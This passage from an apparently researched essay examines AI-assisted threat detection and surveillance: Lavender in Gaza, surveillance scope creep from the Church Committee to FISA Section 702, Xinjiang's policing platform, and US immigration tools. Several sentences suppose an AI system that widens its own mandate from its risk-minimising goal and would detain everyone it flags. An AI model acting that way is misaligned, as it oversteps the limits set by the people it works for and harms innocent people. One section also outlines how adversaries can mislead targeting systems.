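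The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. They described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. They added that analysts must independently check every target. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a much less thorough check, sometimes lasting about 20 seconds.

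The denial that any such prediction takes place is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers said publicly before the war. In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. He added that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

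Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two accounts by suggesting that the IDF described what the software was for and how targeting should work, while the officers described what happened under pressure in the first weeks of the war. In a reply to the article, a former military lawyer objected that anonymous sources may be biased or may know only part of the process. The objection is fair, especially for the 37,000 names and the 10% error rate, which rest on anonymous testimony. The evidence that a scoring tool exists is stronger. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the tools were used more for speed than for accuracy, but says that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

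No independent measurement of Lavender's accuracy appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026.

### Why mistakes seldom come to light

A system that looks for attackers gets very little ground truth, the engineers' term for reliable labels. A bank that blocks a customer's card by mistake, by contrast, usually finds out within hours because the customer calls to complain. The complaint gives the bank a reliable label that its software can learn from.

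Attackers are rare and they hide. The authorities mostly know about the ones they have caught, so an algorithm trained on those cases will flag people who resemble the careless attackers. People may also disagree about who counts as a threat, and more data cannot settle that. One officer who spoke to +972 Magazine asked whether someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or who left the group years ago, is an operative.

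Acting on a flag often destroys the evidence that could have shown it was wrong. A man killed in an air strike can't explain why he had the phone that got him flagged. Just Security cites records in which US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". A detained man is still alive, but if he never attacks anyone, officials can say that detention prevented an attack, and he can hardly prove otherwise.

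The mistake may then spread. If the agency records the dead man as a militant, his brother and colleagues now appear to have a militant among their phone contacts, which raises their scores. If engineers later use his record as a training example, the software also becomes more likely to flag strangers who live as he did. Both can happen without bad faith if nobody has a reason to reopen the record.

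When a bomb goes off, newspapers and legislators ask why the system did not flag the bomber, while an innocent man jailed because of a false alarm attracts much less attention. Officials therefore hear about nearly all the misses and few of the false alarms, and will tend to lower the threshold for flagging people. An AI that learned from the same reports would tend to do the same.

An agency can reduce the problem by checking how many of the people it flags are real threats. It could have a separate team thoroughly investigate a random sample of them before anyone acts, and repeat this whenever the threshold changes. The sample that Israeli staff reportedly took was a step in this direction. But such checks are slow, and the gaps in monitoring that GAO found at the Pentagon suggest that agencies don't always plan for them.

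### How an enemy can mislead the system

A customer-scoring program works partly because shoppers don't care how it scores them. Militants care a great deal, and they can leave their phones at home, give them to relatives or send messages by hand. In a 2010 letter quoted by The Intercept, Bin Laden warned his deputies that journalists who came to meet him might be under surveillance without knowing it, and he named Zaidan. The more careful an enemy is, the larger the share of flagged people who never thought they had anything to hide.

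An enemy can also make innocent people look guilty. Lavender sometimes flagged people using an operative's old phone, according to +972 Magazine's sources. A group that knew this could sell its old phones in a market. It could also add strangers to its chat groups, since a book by the commander of Unit 8200 lists being in a chat group with a known militant as a possible sign of guilt. Such tricks would waste the defender's time, and any resulting strikes would kill civilians and probably win the group recruits.

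War can make the features unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. The same book mentions frequent changes of phone and address, which may well be suspicious in peacetime. But on 13 October 2023 Israel told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave their homes, and after that a change of address was hardly suspicious. It is not known whether Lavender relied on this feature or whether engineers adjusted it.

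Secrecy makes a system harder to fool, because an enemy who doesn't know which features it relies on can't easily avoid or fake them. It also prevents outsiders from finding the system's errors. A defence ministry will nearly always choose secrecy, and not unreasonably, but it then has to do all the checking itself.

### When a flag only starts an inquiry

People make the same kinds of mistake. Informants lie to settle scores, and tired or angry analysts see what they expect to see. B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Just Security similarly sees no particular legal reason to treat a programme like SKYNET differently from an informant, since both can be wrong. A fair comparison would test software and analysts on the same cases, but no such test of SKYNET or Lavender is public. However, a bad feature in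 the software affects everyone in the database at once, whereas a prejudiced analyst can ruin the lives only of the people whose files he handles.

More data can help a great deal, as when extra training examples cut SKYNET's measured false alarms by a factor of more than 20. A second check can help even more. If a different detector with the same error rates examined everyone the first had flagged at home, about 2,550 plotters and 260 innocent people would remain, and 91% of the flags would be right. This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. A second program that reads the same phone records will probably be wrong about the same journalist, but a detective who visits him is much more likely to notice his profession.

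Even a list that is 99% wrong can be valuable to investigators. The detector narrows a search of 260 million adults to about 262,600 and misses only 26 plotters. If each name took one day to investigate, about 1,200 investigators could finish in a year, which a large country could afford. The CIA found bin Laden partly by tracking one of his couriers through phone-calling patterns. Most people on such a list would lose privacy and perhaps face an awkward conversation, a real harm that many voters might still accept.

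The harm therefore depends heavily on what happens to people after they are flagged, and an order to eliminate threats increases it. A court would not convict someone on a 1% chance of guilt, but a system that minimises total risk would put a person with a 1% chance of being a plotter near the top of its list, because he is about a thousand times more dangerous than the average citizen. Detaining all 262,600 people would remove 99% of the plotters, and the system's formula would give no weight to the harm done to the quarter of a million innocent detainees.

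## How powers meant for foreign enemies have been used at home

A search of 260 million adults would happen only if a country used a tool built for foreign enemies on its own people. Governments have done this without AI. The American cases are among the best documented because the Senate made the intelligence agencies open their files in the 1970s and Congress has more recently made them publish yearly figures.

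Scope creep is the gradual widening of a mandate beyond its original limits, in this case from foreign enemies to people at home. The agency treats the wider use as part of its normal work, although the law or order that set those limits has not changed. This differs from a lawful change of mission, in which a legislature openly votes to give an agency a new task, even an unwise one. It also differs from abuse, such as an analyst looking up his former wife in an intelligence database, and from error, such as an analyst mistyping a phone number and pulling up a stranger's calls.

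A mandate can creep inward by four routes:

1. The definition of the enemy widens. An agency that watches foreign agents starts to watch people who agree with them, and then people who merely protest.
2. Somebody reuses data or tools. Once an agency holds a large store of foreign messages, searching it for a citizen's name costs very little.
3. Leaders order it. A president wants to know who is behind a protest, and the agency best equipped to find out is one that works abroad.
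4. The system infers it from its goal, as a machine that minimises total risk would do once it had dealt with most of the foreign risk.

Only the fourth route needs AI, and there is no history to test it against. There is plenty for the other three.

### What the Church Committee found

In January 1975 the US Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. Its final report, which includes the *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), covers five programmes that expanded beyond their original purpose.

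SHAMROCK began in 1945, when the Army asked three telegraph companies to go on handing over international telegrams as they had under wartime censorship. The Army wanted the coded messages of foreign governments, and the NSA later took the programme over. In the early 1960s the telegrams began to arrive on magnetic tape instead of paper, so the NSA could sort them by computer and pick out any that mentioned a particular name, including an American's. It was largely this change of format that allowed a programme meant for foreign governments to be reused against Americans. By the early 1970s NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month.

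The NSA at first used its watch lists of names mainly for foreign targets. On 20 October 1967 the Army's intelligence chief, William Yarborough, cabled the NSA's director, Marshall Carter, to ask for any sign that foreigners were influencing riots and protests in the United States. Carter told the other intelligence agencies the next day, and they began to send in the names of Americans. The NSA gave the arrangement a formal charter on 1 July 1969 and called it MINARET. The dates come from exhibits that the Church Committee printed with its hearings. A declassified NSA history later showed that Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, had been on the watch list.

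The CIA began Operation CHAOS because President Lyndon Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. The 1947 law that created the CIA denied it any "internal security functions", but the agency could argue that it was looking for foreigners. It reported several times that it had found no significant foreign control. The White House took this as a reason to look harder, so the CIA collected more and more information on the protesters themselves. In 1969 its director, Richard Helms, sent the White House a paper on student radicals, along with a warning that the part on American students was outside the agency's charter.

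The Army's own surveillance began for a more practical reason. The government was using soldiers to control riots, and their commanders reasonably wanted to know what to expect before they arrived in a city. But almost any political gathering might turn into a riot, so the Army came to treat anyone who might be involved in a riot as a threat. Plainclothes agents were soon attending peaceful rallies and opening files on people who had done nothing except speak at them.

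The FBI launched COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program") in 1956 against the American Communist Party, which it regarded as an arm of the Soviet Union. Over the next twelve years it extended the program to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist groups and the student left. The FBI already worked at home, but it took the program's methods from its fight against foreign agents. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence division, told the Senate's Church Committee that "we did not differentiate" between Soviet agents and domestic groups.

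COINTELPRO is also the closest of the five to threat elimination, because it was meant to disrupt groups as well as watch them. FBI agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and persuaded employers to sack people. The Church Committee called the programme's name a "misnomer for domestic covert action".

| Programme | Years | Scale | How it came to light | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
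| SHAMROCK | 1945–75 | Millions of telegrams | Senate investigators found it in 1975 | The defence secretary stopped it in May 1975 |
| MINARET | 1967–73 | More than 1,600 American names | The NSA's director testified in October 1975 | The NSA stopped after the attorney general questioned its legality |
| CHAOS | 1967–74 | Files on about 7,200 Americans, 300,000 names in an index | The New York Times reported it in December 1974 | The CIA closed it in March 1974 |
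| Army surveillance | Mid-1960s to 1971 | Files on about 100,000 people | Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, described it in a magazine in 1970 | The Pentagon restricted it after Senate hearings |
| COINTELPRO | 1956–71 | 2,370 approved operations | Burglars stole papers from an FBI office in March 1971 | The FBI ended it in April 1971 |

The routes usually worked together. Johnson's question would have led to little without the CIA's existing index and officers abroad. The NSA could hardly have watched for protesters' names if it had no stream of telegrams to search.

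The agencies closed some programmes, including the NSA's MINARET and the CIA's CHAOS, before the public heard of them. MINARET ended because of a legal doubt. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups in security cases, and the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, could not see how the watch lists complied with that ruling. But the ruling came five years after the NSA had begun to watch for Americans systematically, and SHAMROCK continued for three years after it.

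SHAMROCK lasted longest, probably because so few people knew about it. Snider, a lawyer on the committee's staff, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that the committee discovered the programme by following up stray references in papers from another investigation, rather than by auditing the NSA. A retired deputy director of the agency eventually explained what the references meant.

### The law of 1978 and its exception

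Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to hear the government's applications for surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must generally show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone line or other facility to be monitored. Under this test, the NSA could not have added a protester to its list merely because someone at the Pentagon feared riots.

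The Act was enough of a constraint that President George W. Bush bypassed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He authorised the NSA to intercept some of Americans' international communications without the court's approval, which the New York Times revealed in December 2005. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and then, in 2008, Section 702 of FISA, which brought much of the surveillance back under the court's supervision but dropped the requirement for a separate order for each target.

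Under Section 702, the court approves a set of procedures once a year. The agencies may then choose their own targets, who must be foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. American phone and internet companies must hand over the targets' messages. The number of targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies.

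No American can be a target, but many Americans write to people who are. If a businessman in Chicago emails a supplier in Karachi who happens to be a target, the NSA collects both sides of the exchange and stores them in the same database. Analysts can later search that database for the businessman's name without a warrant, though the rules require them to have a specific reason to expect that the search will turn up foreign intelligence. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, but that is still more than 10,000 people and everyone they write to.

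### How often the FBI searched for Americans

Nobody outside the government knew how often the FBI ran these searches until ODNI published a first count in 2022. Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022) reported that the count for 2021 was just under 3.4 million. That total includes duplicates, according to CyberScoop. The table uses the later method, which counts each search term once. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

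| Reporting year | FBI search terms for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 figure overstates the problem. According to the Dayton Daily News, about 1.9 million of those searches came from a single investigation into attempted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in which analysts were looking for potential victims. Excluding those searches, the count still fell by almost 90% in one year, from just over a million to 119,383.

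The number of search terms can also overstate the number of Americans searched for. One American may account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The FBI also sometimes runs many searches at once as a "batch job", and if only one of 50 terms in a batch relates to an American, its systems count all 50 as if they did. The trend in these counts is more reliable than any single number.

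In an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 of these searches as improper, according to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a commentary by the pseudonymous Locke Step. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) also mentions the searches on protesters and Capitol suspects.

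An analyst searched for thousands of people who had given money to a politician's campaign because the analyst believed a foreign power was trying to influence it. That would be a legitimate concern, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

It is harder to say whether all this was scope creep. The FBI blamed most of the improper searches on staff who had misunderstood the rules, and at one time its systems searched Section 702 data unless the user opted out. Running a search without realising it is an error, but when staff in many offices make the same error for years and it always widens the search, the effect on the people concerned is much the same as if the agency had adopted a policy.

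Some evidence suggests that the FBI has not turned the Section 702 database into a general tool for solving crimes. ODNI reports that from 2023 to 2025 the FBI opened no criminal investigations based on Section 702 data into Americans it did not consider national security threats. In 2025 the FBI used 786 of its search terms mainly to protect the person concerned. Searches can also clear people, such as an innocent woman whose name and travel pattern resemble a terrorist's.

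The mission of a surveillance power can also be changed lawfully. In April 2024 Congress added international trafficking in the drugs that drive overdose deaths to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the surveillance court rejected the government's first application to use the new power, because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), objects that a temporary counterterrorism power is now used for counternarcotics and cybersecurity as well. That may be a good argument against the law, but the extension to drugs isn't scope creep, because Congress voted for it and a court checked it.

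### The dispute over a warrant

Critics of Section 702 want the FBI to get a court's approval before it searches the collected data for an American's communications. An amendment to require this failed in the House of Representatives in 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first court to hold that such searches generally need a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case is under appeal.

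The government argues that it has already collected the messages lawfully, so looking at them again is not a new intrusion. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that a second warrant would be a mistake in matters as serious as terrorism and espionage, as quoted in KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The argument is less convincing because no judge made a decision about the American before the messages were first collected. The agencies only had to believe that the person at the other end was a foreigner abroad.

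The dispute helped to end the law, at least for now. Congress passed two short extensions in April 2026, but Section 702 expired on 12 June after the House rejected another by 198 votes to 218, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). Many Democrats were also unwilling to renew it after President Donald Trump made a political ally, Bill Pulte, acting director of national intelligence.

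Collection continues because the court's yearly approvals remain valid after the law expires, and the current one lasts until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) explains in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each of its 350,000 targets, which is hardly possible.

Supporters therefore want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to hurry because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702", according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). As of 30 November, Congress had not renewed the law (*For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress*, Connecticut Public, 2026).

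### Whether scope creep is inevitable

The American record suggests that powers to collect and search information are especially likely to be extended from foreigners to citizens, because a citizen's messages look just like a foreigner's. It doesn't show that every power against foreigners will eventually be used against citizens. The Church Committee was looking for abuses, so it found programmes that had gone wrong. Nobody has compiled a list of programmes that stayed within their limits, and there must be many, since a radar that warns of missiles, for example, is of little use for reading a protester's letters.

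Creep can also be reversed. All five of the early programmes ended, and FISA made the old watch lists much harder to recreate. The FBI's searches for Americans fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2025, even excluding the 1.9 million searches from the cyber investigation.

Both reversals were slow to start but then happened fairly quickly. Congress passed FISA 33 years after SHAMROCK began, but less than four years after the New York Times exposed CHAOS. Section 702 was 14 years old when the public first saw a count of the FBI's searches, and within another three years the count had fallen to about 5,500. In each case, most of the delay was the time it took for anyone outside the agency to see what was happening.

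Most of the recent fall in these searches came before Congress acted. In 2021 the FBI changed its systems so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, and it later required them to write down a reason before searching for an American. Congress put such measures into law only in April 2024, when it also banned most searches that look purely for evidence of a crime. Outside pressure also contributed to the fall, since the FBI had run the searches for years without it. The surveillance court was reading the FBI's compliance reports and criticising what it found, and Section 702 was due to expire, so the FBI knew it would soon have to ask Congress to renew the law.

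The reversal is not complete. The FBI's count rose by about a third in 2025. The number of terms for Americans that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used or approved more than doubled, from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024. The number of foreign targets keeps growing, so the database probably holds more and more Americans' messages even if fewer people search for them. The opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire argues that outsiders can no longer verify the government's record because the government has disabled the bodies that oversaw it. The history of FISA after 2001 shows that a president can secretly bypass a good law, then get much of what he wanted from a new one.

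Some members of Congress are trying to restore the limits by narrowing legal definitions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill, approved by the committee that year but not law, that would confine the National Counterterrorism Center to international terrorism and limit the legal meaning of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The bill would also deny the director of national intelligence any "internal security functions", the same words that were supposed to restrain the CIA. Such definitions help courts and inspectors hold an agency to its limits, but an agency can still knowingly ignore them, as the CIA did with CHAOS.

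### When surveillance no longer takes many people

For most of this history, watching people took a lot of labour. The Army needed separate agents to watch simultaneous rallies in Chicago and Boston. At one minute per telegram, the NSA would have needed about 16 full-time analysts to read the 150,000 telegrams a month that its computer had already picked out. Agencies therefore had to choose whom to watch, whatever their mandate allowed.

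Computers removed part of this limit long before language models existed. At one minute each, the 1.9 million searches in the FBI's cyber investigation would have taken one person more than 17 years. A batch job let analysts run them under a shared justification, but somebody still had to read the results.

Language models can do much of the reading as well. If each of SHAMROCK's 150,000 monthly telegrams ran to 100 words, a model would have 15 million words to read each month. At an assumed price of one dollar per million words, that would cost 15 dollars. The model could also translate the telegrams, summarise each sender's opinions and list who knew whom. Even if the price were a hundred times higher, the monthly bill would be 1,500 dollars, which would not deter any intelligence agency.

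This affects all four routes. A president can ask about protesters without taking officers away from work on foreign enemies, and an agency can widen its definition of the enemy without hiring more people. The wider search may cost so little that nobody has to request a budget for it, which would remove one chance for legislators to ask what the money was for.

Even when surveillance itself takes little labour, investigators still have to visit the people it flags. As long as people do this work, the number of investigators limits how many results they can follow up, but an AI in charge of the whole task could also decide what to do about each person flagged.

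Fewer staff also means fewer potential witnesses. Pyle knew about the Army's files because he had served in its intelligence branch. Only a handful of people understood what SHAMROCK was for, and it stayed secret for 30 years. An automated programme could resemble SHAMROCK more than the Army's network of agents in how few people would be able to reveal it.

AI could also make creep easier to detect. Software can record every search and block any that lack a written reason. The yearly counts of FBI searches exist only because the FBI's systems keep such records. Telegrams and paper files left no comparable record. A well-designed system might give an inspector a fuller account of what an agency had done than Church's staff had.

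ODNI attributes the low number of FBI searches partly to "individual caution" among staff trying to follow the new rules. Some of them presumably considered the risk to their careers before searching for an American's name. An AI agent has no career to lose, so a government that wanted the same restraint from it would have to build limits into its access to the data.

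## How AI is used on a country's own people today

The fullest public record of a state searching its own population for threats comes from Xinjiang, a region in far western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Police there have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data on residents and identifies people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that the regional police had posted purchase notices for it since August 2016.

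The supplier belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. CETC announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract to predict terrorism from data on citizens' everyday behaviour. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a study of the platform's mobile app, links the platform's design to a Chinese army doctrine for joining sensors, computers and command posts into one network.

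In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) used leaked emails to identify another supplier, Landasoft. It had copied its software from i2, a police analysis program that IBM owned. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. CETC may have been the main contractor and Landasoft may have supplied one part, but nobody has confirmed this.

### What the platform collects and flags

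Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, and Cure53, a Berlin security firm, reverse-engineered it. The platform links everything it collects to a person's national identity number. It draws on cameras, some of which recognise faces, and on electricity meters, parcel deliveries and petrol stations where drivers must swipe their identity cards. Gates at some checkpoints secretly read the identifying numbers of phones carried through them. Officials also use the app on home visits to record details such as each resident's height, blood type and religious practice.

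The source code lists 36 types of people who deserve special attention. They include people who:

- seldom use their front door or socialise with neighbours
- have given up their smartphone
- collect money for a mosque "with enthusiasm"
- use an abnormal amount of electricity
- have returned from abroad
- know how to weld and make explosives.

The last of these might interest police anywhere, but most of the others describe ordinary life. The app also treats 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, and it sends officers to question people whose relatives have opened a new phone account.

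Much of this seems to run on simple rules. For example, if the person filling up a car is not its registered owner, the platform flags this for an officer to investigate. Human Rights Watch calls the central system "largely a black box" and could not establish how much it uses learning algorithms. According to Kang, administrators also scored residents out of 100, deducting points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or being Uyghur. So the platform counts as AI only in the broad sense that also covers a Patriot battery, and it did harm without anything like a modern language model.

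When the platform flags someone, an officer receives an "investigative mission" on the app, questions the person, fills in a form and says whether the case needs more investigation. When a checkpoint picks someone out, the code provides for three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

### One week in June 2017

Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform reported 24,412 "suspicious persons" to local officials in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked bulletin, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017).

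| What officials did | People |
|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 |

These figures leave 419 people unaccounted for. Officials detained about two thirds of those flagged, and for each person they treated as a criminal suspect, they sent 22 to the camps they call education. In March 2019 the Chinese government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Officials sent more people than that to the camps in that one week because the platform had flagged them.

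The bulletin also lists problems officials had checking the names. Some people had moved away, some had phones registered to somebody else, and some had died and someone else was using their documents. In most databases, these problems would be reasons to doubt the flag. The Command instead called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and told officials to pursue them harder, so an error in the data could make someone look more dangerous.

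A second leak shows why individuals ended up in the camps. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the same four prefectures, whom the platform had apparently flagged. Officials cited terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of them, but did not allege that these people had committed, supported or plotted violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of a relative. One woman was detained because of four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

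The categories also widened as the campaign went on. An official told Human Rights Watch that officials had begun by arresting people who spread terrorist videos or funded a banned group. Once they had arrest quotas, they started picking up drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people who were lazy. By 2019 the authorities were also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. CETC built another such platform in Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims, under a contract worth nearly $43 million.

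### Beijing's account and the recent evidence

The Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group. It denied large-scale human rights violations and called the United States "a true surveillance state". Riots in Xinjiang did kill hundreds of people in 2009, according to Kang, and bombers struck a railway station and a market in the regional capital in 2014. Chinese officials also claim that their technology identifies criminals precisely, but the two leaks contradict this. Nureli Abliz, a former Xinjiang government engineer, told Kang that officers were told "computers cannot lie" while Landasoft's staff were hurrying to fix a bug that had put hundreds of people in the high-risk category.

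The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang, possibly including crimes against humanity, as Security Management's *UN Investigation Finds China Committed ‘Serious Human Rights Violations’ in Xinjiang* reports. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) finds that some camps appear to have closed, but that mass surveillance continues and hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison.

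The technology has also spread. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, used government purchasing records to show that police are buying AI-enabled biometric equipment in Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong as well as Xinjiang. The Communist Party's list of existential threats, the "Five Poisons", covers certain minorities and democracy activists. The people of Inner Mongolia are not on it, but the police still watch them heavily. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, give some of the official phrases that helped to locate the records, such as "Eliminate Unseen Threats".

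Xinjiang is strong evidence that what counts as a "threat" has no fixed limit and that a state will act on very poor predictions. It is weaker evidence that systems aimed at foreigners will later be used on citizens, because the authorities aimed the platform at their own people from the start. The campaign also needed a huge workforce. The authorities recruited nearly 100,000 police officers and sent 200,000 other officials to visit homes. Some of them eventually tired of the work and began to help residents give harmless answers, which an automated interviewer would have been unlikely to do.

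### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The United States has no known equivalent of the Xinjiang platform, but federal agencies have acquired several of the components, mostly to find people they can deport. American courts can stop the government, and did so repeatedly in 2025.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out most deportations, has used Palantir's case-management software since 2014. In April 2025 it gave Palantir, which also builds the Maven Smart System, a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. The contract documents describe software that helps select people for removal, tracks those who leave on their own and follows each case to its end. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each person and gives a confidence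 score for their current address.

The score estimates where somebody lives, not whether they are dangerous. This differs from Xinjiang because ICE can start from a fact about an individual, such as an expired visa or a judge's order. The weakness is in the data ICE combines with that fact. In 2025 it asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. It received about 47,000, which people had given to pay tax, before a federal judge halted the sharing in November.

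ICE officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in October 2025 that ICE officials considered a match "definitive" and would let an officer disregard a birth certificate. If he is right, ICE officers were getting much the same advice as officers in Xinjiang, although a wrongly detained American can go to court.

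AI's role in other cases is much less certain. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas. When professors' associations challenged the arrests of student activists, officials testified that a team had looked into more than 5,000 people, most of whom were listed on the website of Canary Mission, a group that publishes the names of critics of Israel. In September the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully targeted people for their speech, but the trial did not prove that an algorithm had chosen them.

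Critics fear that the deportation tools will be turned on citizens who protest. In January 2026 a masked immigration officer in Maine told a woman who was filming him that he had a database and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, denied keeping any such database. Palantir has also denied that it is building a master list of Americans. The video shows the officer making the threat, and such a threat can frighten people out of protesting whether or not the database exists.

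### The memorandum on domestic terrorism

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). It directs the FBI's joint terrorism task forces to investigate networks that stir up political violence and to disrupt them before they act. It also describes traits supposedly shared by the people behind such violence, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and extreme views on migration, race and gender. In December the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told the FBI to compile a list of groups that might be involved in domestic terrorism.

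Supporters of the memorandum can point to Kirk's murder, two attempts on Trump's life in 2024 and a shooting at an ICE office in Dallas the day before Trump signed it. Investigating conspiracies before they turn violent is ordinary police work. A memorandum also cannot create a crime. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as acts that endanger human life and break criminal law, and no statute lets the president ban a domestic group as he can a foreign one.

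NSPM-7 places a description of opinions alongside a mandate to prevent violence. A task force that used the description as a search term would have millions of anti-capitalists to investigate, very few of them attackers. NSPM-7 does not order anyone to use AI for this, and there is no public proof that the FBI has done so. But a list of shared beliefs is the kind of input a scoring program needs, and the FBI had less basis than this when it extended COINTELPRO from communists to the student left.

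### Troops in American cities

The Trump administration also sent soldiers into several cities in 2025. About 4,000 members of the National Guard (part-time soldiers who normally serve under state governors) and 700 Marines went to Los Angeles in June after protests against immigration raids. On 2 September federal judge Charles Breyer ruled that the administration had broken the law by having troops control crowds and block traffic. An appeals court put his order on hold.

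In Portland, Oregon, the dispute was about whether there was a threat. The president claimed that the city was "war ravaged". Judge Karin Immergut, whom he had appointed, compared this claim with police reports of small and mostly calm protests and found it "simply untethered to the facts". A panel of appeal judges at first sided with the president, but the full court set that decision aside, and in November Immergut permanently barred the deployment.

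In December, the Supreme Court refused in *Trump v. Illinois* to let the Guard deploy in Chicago while the case continued. The administration had relied on a statute that applies when the president cannot enforce the law with "the regular forces". The Court thought this phrase probably meant the military, so the president could use the statute only if he had legal authority to enforce the law with soldiers, and he had not shown any. On 31 December, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities.

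No public evidence shows that AI chose these cities or picked out people for soldiers to stop. Customs and Border Protection flew Predator drones over Los Angeles during the protests, but people operate those drones, and the agency has used them at the border for years. The deployments are still relevant because judges could test the president's estimate of danger, which consisted of claims about events that other people had seen. A judge would have much less to examine if the estimate were a risk score from a secret model.

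### What US law forbids and what it leaves open

The law that Breyer applied, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorised it. Congress has done so in several statutes. The most important is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops to put down a rebellion or to enforce federal law where the ordinary courts and police cannot. The 1878 Act does not cover the National Guard while it serves under a governor, or civilian agencies such as ICE.

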